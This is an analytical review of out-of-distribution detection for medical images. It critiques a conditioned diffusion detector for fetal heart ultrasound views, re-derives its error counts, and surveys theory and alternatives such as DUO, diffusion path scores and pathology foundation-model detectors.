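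Suppose the classifier mistakes a three-vessel view for a right outflow tract view, which is next to it in the sweep. The label and the image feature then disagree, which never happened in training because the training labels were the true ones. If the label dominates, the model generates the wrong view. This should lower the similarity, but perhaps not by much, because the classifier that computes the features has already misclassified the input as that view. If the image feature dominates, the model generates the correct view, and the detector probably accepts the image with its wrong label.

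The paper shows no example of a mislabelled heart, but its reported numbers limit how many false alarms wrong labels can explain. The classifier is 88% accurate. If that accuracy holds on the test set, it would mislabel about 517 of the 4,309 heart views. The detector wrongly rejected about 865 heart views, so even if it rejected every mislabelled one, about 348 of the rejected views would have had correct labels.

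The classifier must give an abdomen a heart label, and it may well label it a four-chamber view. The diffusion model then generates a four-chamber heart with some of the abdomen's brightness and texture. The detector flags the abdomen only if the classifier's features for the two images differ enough, which is not guaranteed. The classifier was trained to tell heart views apart, which did not require learning what distinguishes a stomach from a heart chamber. If the patterns that led to the four-chamber label also dominate the classifier's features, the similarity will be high and the detector will miss the abdomen.

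The paper's example of an unfamiliar image is an easier case, a fetal head that the classifier labels as a left outflow tract view. Its similarity is 0.68. Mishra and colleagues say the gap between heart and non-heart images is wide enough to separate them. The 0.09 gap separates these two examples, but the detector misjudged about 1,650 of the 7,471 test images.

### The data and the comparison with other detectors

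The images come from 359 ultrasound videos, one per subject, recorded for the PULSE project. Drukker, Sharma and colleagues (2021) describe PULSE in *Transforming obstetric ultrasound into data science* as a study that applies deep learning to several kinds of data from obstetric scans, including ultrasound video and eye tracking. Mishra and colleagues trained their models on 5,000 randomly chosen heart images and used another 500 to check the quality of the generated images. The test set had 4,309 heart views and 3,162 images of the fetal head, abdomen and femur, about 1,000 of each.

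They compared the detector with ALOCC, Deep-MCDD and Graham and colleagues' method, using the original code for each. ALOCC is a generative adversarial network, in which one network reconstructs the image and another scores how real the result looks. Deep-MCDD is a likelihood method that learns a Gaussian distribution for each class. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Detector | AUC | F1-score | Accuracy | Precision |
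|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOCC | 57.22 | 59.34 | 52.28 | 45.63 |
| Graham and colleagues | 63.86 | 63.55 | 60.15 | 50.89 |
| Deep-MCDD | 64.58 | 66.23 | 60.41 | 51.82 |
| Fetal heart detector | 77.60 | 74.29 | 77.95 | 73.34 |

The new detector is clearly the best of the four on these images, but the other three perform poorly. A program that accepted every image would be right 57.7% of the time, because 57.7% of the test images are heart views. Deep-MCDD and Graham and colleagues' method do only slightly better than this, and ALOCC does worse.

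The example images suggest why two of them struggled. ALOCC copied its input, reconstructing both the heart and the head faithfully. Graham and colleagues' model returned a heart view for the head, as intended, but also replaced a four-chamber view with a different heart view.

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 12% in accuracy, 22% in precision and 8% in F1-score. The precision and F1-score figures match the table if they are percentage points above the best competitor. The gain in accuracy is 17.5 points, or 29% in relative terms, so the abstract's 12% is too low on either reading.

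### Recovering the counts

The paper does not list the detector's correct and incorrect decisions, but they follow from its percentages. The F1-score combines precision P and sensitivity R as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which rearranges to

R = F1 · P / (2P − F1) = 0.7429 × 0.7334 / (1.4668 − 0.7429) ≈ 0.753

The recall implies that the detector caught about 2,380 of the 3,162 unfamiliar images and missed 782. The precision implies that it wrongly rejected 865 heart views. These counts give an accuracy of 77.95%, which matches the reported figure.

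The same calculation works for Deep-MCDD, whose threshold suited the task poorly. Deep-MCDD caught 2,901 unfamiliar images, more than the new detector, but also rejected 2,697 of the 4,309 heart views. For ALOCC and the method from Graham et al., the counts give accuracies of about 50.8% and 58.9%, one to two percentage points below the reported values. At least one figure in each of those rows must be wrong, though the errors are too small to change the ranking.

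### What each condition adds

Mishra and colleagues also tested the model without conditions and with each condition alone. They report accuracy, precision and AUC for these versions, which are again enough to calculate the counts.

| Conditions | Unfamiliar images missed | Heart views wrongly rejected | Accuracy | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 1,928 | 68.16% | 58.44% | 69.61% |
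| Class label | 601 | 1,312 | 74.39% | 66.12% | 75.27% |
| Image feature | 635 | 1,082 | 77.02% | 70.02% | 77.40% |
| Both | 782 | 865 | 77.95% | 73.34% | 77.60% |

Conditioning more than halved the number of wrongly rejected heart views but increased the number of missed unfamiliar images by almost three quarters. This fits the main argument for conditioning, that it helps the model reconstruct familiar images. It also suggests that conditioning makes reconstructions of unfamiliar images somewhat closer to the originals. Using a different threshold for each version could have produced a similar pattern, and the paper does not say whether all four versions used 0.73.

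Most of the detector's performance comes from the image feature, since adding the label to it raises the AUC by only 0.2 points. That gain could easily be due to chance. If all 7,471 images were independent, each of these AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The true uncertainty is larger, because the test set averages at least 20 images per subject and images of the same fetus resemble one another. The paper gives no confidence intervals and reports only one result per version.

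Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this gain is small but argue that the combined model is the best because its precision is 3 points higher. Precision rose partly because the combined model rejects fewer images. It wrongly rejects 217 fewer heart views than the model conditioned on the image feature alone, but misses 147 more unfamiliar images. A slightly more lenient threshold on the simpler model could have had much the same effect. The simpler model also has a slightly higher F1-score, at 74.6% against 74.3%.

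Which version is better depends on how harmful each error is. If the detector wrongly rejects a heart view, someone has to review it briefly, or the software may use another frame from the same video. If it misses an abdomen, the image gets a heart label and the user gets no warning. For a detector that screens images, the extra 147 misses could therefore matter more than the 217 false alarms.

The paper argues that image features alone are insufficient when the familiar images fall into several classes, but these results give little support for that. A heart image's averaged features probably contain much of the same information as its class label, since the five views differ in the number and size of their dark areas. The label may help more where classes differ mainly in layout, which averaging tends to hide.

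### The reported AUC

The AUC figures in the paper are probably not AUROCs in the usual sense, which cover every possible threshold. If someone calculates the area from accept-or-reject decisions instead, the curve has only one corner, and the area under it is simply

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2

For the full detector this is (75.27% + 79.93%) / 2 = 77.60%, which is the reported AUC. The formula also matches the reported AUC to two decimal places for the label alone, the image feature alone and Deep-MCDD. Four such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the formula gives 70.5% for the unconditional model, whose reported AUC is 69.61%, and the figures for the remaining two detectors are too inconsistent to check.

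If this is right, each AUC measures a detector at a single threshold. The fetal heart detector's true AUROC is probably higher than 77.6%, because a full curve usually lies above the straight lines on either side of the corner. Its competitors' true AUROCs are probably higher too, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The 77.6% would also not be comparable with AUROCs from other papers.

The figures also depend on how Mishra and colleagues chose each threshold, which the paper does not explain. They say the method needs no labelled data from unfamiliar classes, which is true of the training. But if they chose the threshold of 0.73 using results on heads, abdomens and femurs, the detector did use unfamiliar examples, and a hospital without any might get worse results.

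### Diffusion or classifier features

Even without conditions, the model beats Graham and colleagues' method by 5.8 points of AUC and 8.0 points of accuracy, although both are then unconditional diffusion models that tend to return an arbitrary heart view. Something other than conditioning must therefore account for a good part of the full detector's 13.7-point lead over that method.

The score is a likely cause. Graham and colleagues compare images by pixel differences and by features from a network trained on everyday photographs, while the fetal heart detector uses features from a network trained on fetal hearts with view labels. The autoencoder, the noise levels and the thresholds may also have contributed. Scoring both sets of reconstructions with both methods would have separated these effects, but the paper reports no such test.

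When the reconstruction is an arbitrary heart view, the detector is in effect comparing the input's features with those of a randomly chosen heart. It could do the same with a stored training image and no diffusion model. When the class label is the only condition, the reconstruction resembles a random heart of the predicted view. The average features of that view in the training set might work just as well, and they would be less noisy than a single random example.

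A detector of this kind would be an important baseline because it needs one pass through the classifier instead of 100 through the denoiser, but Mishra and colleagues did not include one. Deep-MCDD comes closest because it also models each class in a feature space, but it learns that space with its own training objective. Without a test of the classifier's features alone, it is unclear how much the diffusion model adds to them. The strongest evidence that it adds something is the gain from the image feature, because a class average contains no information about the individual patient.

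Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* that comparing classifier features can work without a generative model. Their method finds the regions that influenced the classifier's prediction, darkens them, and measures how much the features change. The features of familiar images should change more, because the classifier relies on specific regions in them. In 16 tests, the AUROC ranged from 93.1% to 99.7%. The familiar images were skin photographs or tissue slides, and the unfamiliar ones were chest X-rays, head CT and everyday photographs, so the tests didn't include unfamiliar images that closely resembled the familiar ones.

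Wong and colleagues tested eight classifier-based detectors on fetal ultrasound, including two that estimate how densely the training images fill the feature space around a new image. They built each detector on four classifiers, one each for predicting the anatomical plane, the scanner, the image file type and the mother's body mass index group. The detectors built on the plane classifier were by far the best at detecting images of other planes from the same source as the training data. This supports using features from a classifier trained to predict anatomy, as the fetal heart detector does.

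Detectors built on the scanner classifier were better at recognising images from another site or from less advanced machines, but worse at deciding when the plane classifier should abstain. Wong and colleagues cite the fetal heart detector but did not run it, and their images differ from those of Mishra and colleagues, so the two papers' results cannot be compared directly.

### How broad the test was

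The test included only three of the 12 anatomies besides the heart, and the paper does not give separate results for those three. This matters most for the abdomen, because it looks very similar to the heart. The test set has about 1,050 images of each anatomy, so the detector missed about a quarter of the abdomen images if the 782 missed images were spread evenly across the three anatomies, and about three quarters if they were all abdomens. The overall figures fit either case, so they don't show how well the detector handles the heart lookalikes that motivated its design.

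All the images come from one project, PULSE. According to *Task model-specific operator skill assessment in routine fetal ultrasound scanning*, which used PULSE data, operators performed the scans at a single hospital trust in Oxford on one scanner model, the GE Voluson E8. This helps the test because the detector had to separate hearts from other anatomies by image content rather than by differences between scanners or hospitals. However, the results cannot show how many normal hearts the detector would reject in images from another scanner model.

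The paper calls the test set "held-out" but does not say whether its images come from different subjects than the training images. Neighbouring video frames can be almost identical, so if frames of the same fetus appeared in both sets, the heart views in the test set would be unusually similar to the training images and the false alarm count would be too low.

The heart images in the test are also standard views. A live sweep contains many frames that fall between two views, or between the abdomen and the heart, and even experts disagree about them. For *MCAT*, a later study of fetal heart videos, Mishra, Saha and colleagues (2025) asked two fetal cardiologists to mark the standard frames in the same recordings. Their agreement was only 66% on the kappa statistic, where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect. A detector that runs on every frame would meet many such frames,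 and experts would disagree about whether some of its apparent errors were wrong.

### Later work

No other group appears to have replicated the fetal heart detector. Members of the original group have continued to work on fetal heart scans, but with other methods.

*MCAT* addresses much the same practical problem, finding the useful heart frames in a scan. The user supplies an example image of the wanted view, and a transformer network returns the part of the video that shows it. One of its two ultrasound datasets comes from PULSE and covers eight planes, including views of the head, abdomen and femur. The 2023 detector was not trained on these anatomies, but MCAT's training data includes them as labelled classes. Labelling them is reasonable when the other anatomies are known in advance and examples are plentiful, as in routine scans, but it does not help with images that nobody anticipated.

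The other ultrasound dataset consists of ten-second sweeps across the heart. The sweeps begin with the abdominal view, so here too a detector should not reject the abdomen.

Saha, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging*, trained models on videos of healthy hearts to flag malformed ones. A network learns to give consistent features to different crops of the same video, and a nearest-neighbour method classifies new clips from those features. This approach uses no diffusion model and is closer to the simple feature comparison that the 2023 tests lacked.

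The study used data from five hospitals and ten ultrasound machines, so it gives some idea of how well a model from one hospital works elsewhere. The researchers trained one model at each of three hospitals and tested them on 29 videos from a hospital in Australia, of which 8 showed a malformed heart. (These counts are calculated from the reported percentages.) The model from Oxford flagged none of the eight. The model from the Royal Brompton Hospital in London flagged seven, but also flagged 20 of the 21 healthy hearts. A single model trained on the videos from all three hospitals also missed all eight.

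Merging the weights of the three separate models worked much better, with six malformed hearts flagged and one false alarm. The numbers are very small, and flagging malformed hearts is harder than rejecting abdomens. Still, one single-hospital model accepted nearly everything and another rejected nearly everything, even though the researchers had cropped the videos to the heart to remove site-specific details. A fixed threshold such as 0.73 could accept too many images or reject too many if a hospital applied it to images from a different scanner.

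## Unfamiliar images that are easy to reconstruct, and the scores proposed in reply

A detector with a single threshold relies on unfamiliar images having larger reconstruction errors than familiar ones. Javid and colleagues proved that this order can reverse even for an ideal denoiser, one that has learned the familiar images perfectly, so more training data or a larger network cannot rule the problem out. Their proof splits the difference in error into two parts, which helps predict when the order will reverse.

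### The two parts of the error gap

An ideal denoiser D returns the average of all the familiar images that could lie behind a noisy image xₜ. Imagine also an ideal denoiser D′ for the unfamiliar images. No real detector has D′, but it helps with the calculation. On an unfamiliar image x₀, the error of D is

x₀ − D(xₜ) = [x₀ − D′(xₜ)] + [D′(xₜ) − D(xₜ)]

Squaring this produces the squares of both brackets and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the errors of D′ cancel out for any given xₜ. Subtracting the average squared error of D on familiar images then gives the gap between the two groups:

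Δ(t) = [V′(t) − V(t)] + M(t)

V is the average squared error of D on familiar images, and V′ is the average squared error of D′ on unfamiliar images. Each denoiser is the best one for its group, so V′ − V measures how much harder the unfamiliar images are to denoise, and it is negative if they are easier. The mismatch term M is the average squared difference between the outputs of D and D′ on noised unfamiliar images. It is the extra error from using D instead of D′ on those images, and it cannot be negative.

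Detection requires Δ to be positive. The usual argument for reconstruction error includes the mismatch but not the difference in difficulty. If the unfamiliar images are easy enough to reconstruct, the difference in difficulty outweighs the mismatch, and they get lower errors than the familiar images.

The mismatch can also be written in terms of probability densities:

M(t) = ((1 − ᾱₜ)² / ᾱₜ) · E ‖∇log pₜ(xₜ) − ∇log qₜ(xₜ)‖²

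Here pₜ is the density of noised familiar images, qₜ is the density of noised unfamiliar images, ∇ gives the direction in which the log density rises fastest, and E averages over noised unfamiliar images. Javid and colleagues count time from pure noise at t = 0 to a clean image at t = 1. The formulas here keep the convention that a larger t means more noise, so their signal weight αₜ becomes √ᾱₜ and their noise weight βₜ becomes √(1 − ᾱₜ).

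### A worked example with one pixel

Suppose each image is a single pixel whose brightness is normally distributed with mean 0, and with variance 1 for familiar images and 0.04 for unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the noise level is set so that ᾱₜ = 0.5, which makes the squared weights of signal and noise both 0.5.

The ideal denoiser for the familiar images is then D(xₜ) = √0.5 · xₜ. Since xₜ = √0.5 · x₀ + √0.5 · ε, its error is 0.5x₀ − 0.5ε, and its mean squared error is 0.25 · Var(x₀) + 0.25.

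| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the images | 1 | 0.04 |
| Error with the familiar images' denoiser | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Error with the group's own ideal denoiser | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The gap is 0.26 − 0.50 = −0.24. The difficulty term contributes 0.04 − 0.50 = −0.46 and the mismatch contributes 0.26 − 0.04 = 0.22. D is clearly the wrong denoiser for the unfamiliar images, since its error on them is more than six times the smallest possible. But that error is still lower than its error on the familiar images, so a score based on error alone would rate the unfamiliar images as more familiar.

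With enough noise draws to average out chance, the AUROC in this example is 12.6%. With ten independent pixels instead of one, it falls below 0.01%. Extra pixels normally help a detector, but here they make it rank familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order more consistently.

The gap is −0.96 · (1 − ᾱₜ)², which is negative at every noise level, so averaging over many levels cannot correct the order. The full denoising loop doesn't correct it either, because an ideal sampler returns one plausible familiar image instead of the average of such images. This adds 0.5 to both errors and leaves the gap at −0.24.

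### Dim and low-contrast scans

Reducing an image's contrast to a fifth divides its variance by 25. The example, in which the variance falls from 1 to 0.04, therefore describes a scan that has kept its average brightness but lost most of its contrast. The denoiser's estimates stay close to such a scan because it has little detail to get wrong.

Darkening also moves the average brightness away from its usual value. In the example, a shift of m standard deviations adds 0.25m² to the error on unfamiliar images. At a shift of about 0.98 standard deviations, this error equals the error on familiar images, and at larger shifts it is higher, as detection requires. Whether a dark scan is detected therefore depends on how much contrast it has lost and how far its brightness has moved. One latent model rated darkened head CT scans as more familiar than normal ones, which fits this pattern, although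 models with more compressed codes detected them.

Rejecting images with unusually small errors, as well as those with unusually large ones, would only partly solve the problem. A lower limit would flag the plain low-contrast scan, but at a shift of 0.98 the difficulty and mismatch terms cancel, so unfamiliar images have the same average error as familiar ones.

More generally, for normally distributed images with the same mean, the order is always wrong if the unfamiliar images vary less in at least one direction and more in none. If they vary just as much but in different directions, the gap is never negative. Reconstruction error is therefore better at detecting an unfamiliar organ with as much contrast and detail as the familiar one than at detecting a nearly blank image.

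Javid and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in trained networks, using CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. They also used a denoiser trained on house numbers to estimate V′ and M. House numbers were so much easier to denoise that the mismatch made up only 18% to 51% of the difference. The sum of the estimated parts was within 8.3% of the observed gap, so imperfect training explains little of the reversal.

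The proof covers average squared pixel error but not LPIPS or the classifier features that the fetal heart detector compares, and these may capture a change that squared error misses.

### What conditioning can and cannot repair

Familiar images are hard to reconstruct partly because they fall into several classes. Suppose half of the familiar images have a value of +1, the other half have −1, and the unfamiliar images have 0. At high noise the denoiser cannot tell the two classes apart, so it returns a value near 0. The error is then about 1 for familiar images and about 0 for unfamiliar ones.

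A correct class label fixes this completely, because the denoiser then returns +1 or −1. The error is 0 for familiar images and 1 for unfamiliar images, whatever label the unfamiliar ones get. Javid and colleagues prove a more general version of the problem, with familiar images on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones halfway between them. Unfamiliar images have lower reconstruction error than familiar ones when the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, and higher error when the noise is small.

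Conditioning on a class label cannot correct the scores when an unfamiliar image is easier to reconstruct than ordinary images with the same label. For example, if ordinary four-chamber views vary a lot in texture, a smooth, low-contrast image may be easier to denoise than they are, even when all the images are labelled as four-chamber views.

Conditioning on image features can reduce the remaining variation, but it may do so for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose a condition accounts for three quarters of the variance in each group of the one-pixel example, leaving 0.25 for familiar images and 0.01 for unfamiliar ones. At the same noise level, the error falls from 0.50 to 0.20 for familiar images and from 0.26 to 0.05 for unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar images still have the lower error.

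Conditioning therefore helps when it makes familiar images easier to reconstruct without doing the same for unfamiliar ones. Mishra and colleagues don't report the average reconstruction error for either group, so the fetal heart results don't show how much conditioning changed the reconstruction of each.

### DUO: measuring how internal features respond

Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, adds a second measurement to the reconstruction error: how strongly the denoiser's internal features change when its input changes slightly. The idea comes from an identity for the ideal denoiser:

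Cov(x₀ | xₜ) = ((1 − ᾱₜ) / √ᾱₜ) · ∂D(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the clean image, and the derivative on the right is the denoiser's sensitivity to its input. In the example with two classes at +1 and −1, a noisy image near the midpoint could have come from either class. A small change in that image shifts which class is more likely, so the denoiser's output changes a lot. Noisy versions of unfamiliar images at the midpoint fall in this region more often than noisy versions of familiar ones, so the average sensitivity is higher for unfamiliar images even when their reconstruction error is lower.

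DUO works on an already trained, unconditional diffusion model:

1. It adds a low or moderate amount of noise to the image and reads the features at one layer in the second half of the network.
2. It nudges the noisy image forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and records how the features change.
3. It sums the three largest eigenvalues of the responses, which measure the strength of the reaction along its main directions.
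4. It repeats this at three noise levels and converts the results to a standardised score, z_J, using familiar calibration images.
5. It computes a standardised reconstruction error, z_R, from a single denoising step at each of five noise levels.
6. It combines the two as S = γ · z_R + (1 − γ) · z_J, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The nudges take 192 passes through the network, and computing the reconstruction error takes 5. Processing an image took 0.28 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore, a detector that estimates the same kind of uncertainty from the denoiser's output.

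DUO chooses the layer and γ without unfamiliar images, using familiar images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or flipped vertically as stand-ins. It chooses noise levels at which the sensitivity of ordinary familiar images is most stable. Rotation is a sensible choice for photographs and upright chest X-rays, but it would work badly for tissue slides, which have no natural upright position, and for fetal scans, where the heart can appear at many angles.

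The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of the 12 pairs of image collections that Javid and colleagues tested.

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 14.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-100 → house numbers | 12.2 | 89.9 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| House numbers → CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 86.1 | 99.5 |
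| CIFAR-100 → faces | 69.7 | 50.1 | 54.4 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 70.4 | 85.6 | 89.7 |

Sensitivity almost entirely solves the house-number problem for CIFAR-10, but the theory only partly explains why. In the one-pixel example, the derivative of D is √0.5 for every input, so sensitivity carries no information, as Javid and colleagues acknowledge, and would perform no better than guessing. For images that are smooth or low in contrast, the case for DUO rests on experiments.

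Reconstruction error still works better when the familiar images are house numbers and the unfamiliar ones are more complex photographs. It also worked better when CIFAR-100 photographs were familiar and faces were unfamiliar, but DUO gave it too little weight on that pair. Choosing the layer and noise levels from familiar images alone can give poor results. On the same pair, choosing them with the help of other images from the same face collection raised the result from 54.4% to 76.9%.

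The reconstruction score in the table is also a weak baseline, because it uses squared error alone. Graham and colleagues' multi-level method, which adds LPIPS, averaged 81.7% over the same pairs, so DUO's lead over a good reconstruction detector is 8 points. No experiment used clinical images as the familiar set. The closest test used microscope images as the unfamiliar set for a model trained on human faces.

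Another detector uses internal features without nudging the input. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, add a little noise, run the network once, and take the mean and spread of each feature channel at one or two layers. The score is the average squared deviation of these statistics from their typical values on familiar images, with each squared deviation divided by the statistic's variance on those images. On small photographs, statistics from a single late layer were already highly competitive, so much of the useful information is available without reconstruction.

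Rouzoumka and colleagues also warn that comparisons between diffusion detectors are often unfair, because papers use different trained networks, noise scales and amounts of computation. For example, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the inpainting method Lift, Map, Detect scored 99.2% in its own paper but 82.1% in Javid and colleagues' comparison. This gap is larger than most improvements reported for new detectors.

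### Scoring the path into noise

A detector can also examine how an image turns into noise, without reconstructing it. Running DDIM in reverse, as DiffGuard does, moves an image towards noise along a fixed path. The denoiser predicts the noise at each step, and these predictions determine the direction and speed of the image's movement.

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, proposed scoring the diffusion path by its rate of change and its curvature. They first confirmed that likelihood fails for diffusion models too, with an AUROC of 9.1% for CIFAR-10 against images of house numbers. On the same pair, the rate of change, measured by the size of the model's predictions along the path, gave 85.6%, and the curvature, measured by the size of the changes between predictions, gave 96.5%. Both path scores used a model trained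 on a different collection of photographs, ImageNet.

Abdi and colleagues adapted this to medical images using five steps:

s(x) = ‖Σ ε̂(xₜ, t)‖ᵖ + ‖Σ ∂ε̂(xₜ, t)/∂t‖ᵖ, with p = 3

The left-hand sum adds up the noise predictions, and the right-hand sum adds up how fast they change. The method then fits a smooth density curve to the scores of familiar validation images and treats an image as suspicious if its score falls where familiar scores are rare, whether above or below the usual range. An ordinary threshold on reconstruction error fails because it depends on knowing in advance whether unfamiliar images will score high or low, and the density curve removes that need.

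The theory behind the path score is only suggestive. Heng and colleagues show that the difference between two distributions depends on the differences between their noise predictions along the path. But the detector compares only the sizes of predictions, and two quite different predictions can have the same size. In their example with two normally distributed clouds, the score depends only on how far each cloud's centre is from zero, so it could not distinguish two clouds at equal distances on opposite sides.

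Abdi and colleagues trained the diffusion model for the main version of their detector on one large medical dataset and applied it to others without retraining. The baseline for comparison is a reconstruction method that they conditioned on healthy images and scored by LPIPS and pixel error together. All figures are AUROC percentages. Near-OOD images come from classes left out of the familiar dataset, often diseased images where the familiar ones are healthy, and far-OOD images come from the other datasets.

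| Familiar dataset | Path score, near-OOD | Reconstruction, near-OOD | Path score, far-OOD | Reconstruction, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.6 | 84.2 | 95.6 | 86.0 |
| Skin lesions | 77.3 | 74.8 | 99.1 | 66.0 |
| Colon tissue | 92.1 | 83.4 | 96.6 | 91.4 |
| Kidney cells | 64.6 | 62.4 | 99.9 | 80.0 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 86.8 | 82.6 | 100 | 72.8 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 89.3 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
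| Average | 83.3 | 75.8 | 93.7 | 77.4 |

The path score was better in all 12 comparisons, though by only two or three points for skin lesions and kidney cells on near-OOD images and for COVID-19 X-rays on far-OOD images. It needed 5 passes through the network instead of 100 and took 55 milliseconds per image instead of 940.

Other methods beat the path score on some datasets. On near-OOD kidney cells, an energy-based model trained with synthetic outliers reached 83.4%, almost 19 points higher. On far-OOD images for the COVID-19 dataset, the path score reached only 70.7%, while a different score based on the noising path reached 87.7% and even the reconstruction model reached 82.3% using LPIPS alone. One possible reason for the path score's low result is that the "far" images include the pneumonia dataset, which also consists of chest X-rays. But when the pneumonia dataset was the familiar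 one, the path score reached 100%.

Performance depended heavily on the training data. A model trained on everyday photographs reached only 59.7% on near-OOD blood cells, compared with 88.6% for one trained on blood cells and 89.6% for one trained on colon tissue. Pooling all the colour medical datasets gave a larger and more varied training set, but the result, 77.5%, was worse than with either uniform set. Retraining the model for each familiar dataset raised the far-OOD average to 98.3% but lowered the near-OOD average to 77.8%. A hospital would therefore have to decide which kind of unfamiliar image matters more. The retrained version may be the better choice for screening out images of other organs before they reach a heart classifier.

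All the images were reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, which can erase the fine detail that separates a subtle abnormality from normal tissue. Abdi and colleagues concede that the path score cannot show where an image is abnormal, an ability they call a key advantage of other diffusion methods. A person who receives a rejected scan would have little more than a low density to explain the rejection.

### Pathology slides and pretrained features

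Digital pathology tests reconstruction differently, because one slide can contain tumour, normal tissue, fat and inflammation. In *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024), Linmans, Raya and colleagues applied AnoDDPM, the single-level method first used on brain scans, to small patches of tissue. Its AUROC was 94.1% on one task and 86.9% on another, better than the other unsupervised methods they compared. They also used fast samplers to run it on every slide in the test set of Camelyon16, a public challenge on finding breast cancer in lymph nodes.

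The model replaced abnormal patches with more benign-looking tissue. Reconstruction-based detection relies on this behaviour but often fails to achieve it. The model still performed considerably worse than fully supervised methods, so a laboratory with good annotations of the abnormality it wants to find has little reason to prefer reconstruction.

The main alternative in pathology is now the foundation model, a large network trained once on a huge collection of slides. A detector can use its features without training a generative model. In 2025, Pocevičiūtė, Ding and colleagues examined whether foundation models would make reconstruction-based detectors obsolete. According to *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026), that study showed that existing pathology detectors do not generalise well to slides from other institutions.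 This is a serious weakness, especially as Kahya and colleagues count the study among those that tested mainly obvious differences, such as healthy colon tissue against prostate cancer.

Kahya and colleagues' detector, ZIO, uses foundation models that place images and text in a shared feature space. It represents each familiar class by averaging the features of the disease's written name with those of a single example slide. A new slide's score is its highest cosine similarity to any class, and a low score means the slide is probably unfamiliar. ZIO needs no training beyond the extensive training already done on the foundation models.

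In the main test, the familiar classes were the two most common types of lung cancer. The table shows results for whole slides. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar slides that ZIO would accept if its threshold were set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar slides | AUROC | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer (glioblastoma) | 98.9% | 4.9% |
| Colon cancer | 98.7% | 6.4% |
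| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 25.1% |
| Uterine cancer | 93.7% | 37.7% |

All of these slides come from the same consortium as the familiar ones, which makes the results more convincing, because features from pathology foundation models also carry information about the institution that produced a slide. Surprisingly, ZIO detected colon cancer much more easily than uterine cancer, although Kahya and colleagues class colon cancer as near-OOD and uterine cancer as far-OOD.

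The AUROC fell to 87.0% in a separate test that used rare lung cancers as the unfamiliar slides. ZIO also did worse on some tasks when it used features of small patches instead of whole slides. For colon cancer from the main test's consortium, for example, the AUROC dropped to 81.2% and the share of unfamiliar slides wrongly accepted rose to 80%.

Pretrained features can also rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. When the familiar slides had an antibody-based stain and the unfamiliar slides showed brain tumours with the standard stain, a version of ZIO that used only written class names had an AUROC of 14.7%. Adding one example slide per class raised it to 99.6%.

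ZIO outperformed 40 other detectors that used the same features, but none of them was a diffusion model. Linmans and colleagues also used different tasks, so their results and ZIO's do not show which approach is better.

*StaDis* (2025) perturbs the tissue image and scores how stable the pretrained features remain, a measurement loosely similar to DUO's. It ranked first in 23 of 38 pathology experiments and second in 10. Together with ZIO, it makes pretrained features the natural first choice for pathology, where suitable foundation models exist.

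### What reconstruction still offers

The strongest remaining argument for reconstruction is that a person can use the reconstructed image to check the detector's decision, which a path score or a cosine similarity doesn't allow. If a detector rejects a heart scan and the reconstruction shows a heart chamber in place of the stomach, a sonographer can check the decision in seconds. A reviewer can also see when the model has returned the wrong heart view, which would suggest a false alarm.

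Reconstruction also locates the problem, which matters when only part of an image is unusable. *DiffusionQC* (2026) uses a diffusion model to find artefacts on tissue slides, treating them as OOD regions. It learns from rough outlines of clean tissue, so nobody has to mark every artefact. It matched or outperformed the best existing method with far fewer training resources, and it still detected artefacts reasonably well on new stains, where supervised models typically fail. A single score for the whole slide would be much less useful here, because a pathologist could still read the clean parts.

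Reconstruction error is most useful as a score when unfamiliar images are at least as hard to denoise as familiar ones. If some unfamiliar images are available, this is easy to measure by training a second denoiser on them, as Javid and colleagues did with house numbers. For the fetal heart detector, this would mean training a denoiser on abdomens. If abdomens were much easier to denoise than hearts, squared reconstruction error would be a poor score however well the conditioning worked.

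## Measuring a detector: test sets, thresholds and prevalence

A detector may catch almost every unfamiliar image of one kind and miss almost every one of another. More testing cannot fully solve this, because nobody can test every kind. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which unfamiliar images are relevant. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses learning theory to reach a similar conclusion, that whether a detector can learn the task depends on the distributions involved. A test result therefore applies to the kinds of image in the test set, and anyone who relies on it assumes that the clinic will receive similar ones.

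### Keeping patients apart

Two images of one patient share anatomy and usually scanner settings, so an image is easier for a model that has trained on another image of the same person. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* measured this effect in three networks trained to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy controls. Splitting the data by slice, so that the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, raised accuracy by 25 to 55 percentage points compared with splitting it by person. With randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing about disease to learn, the networks still reached 95% accuracy when the data was split by slice, but only 50% when it was split by person.

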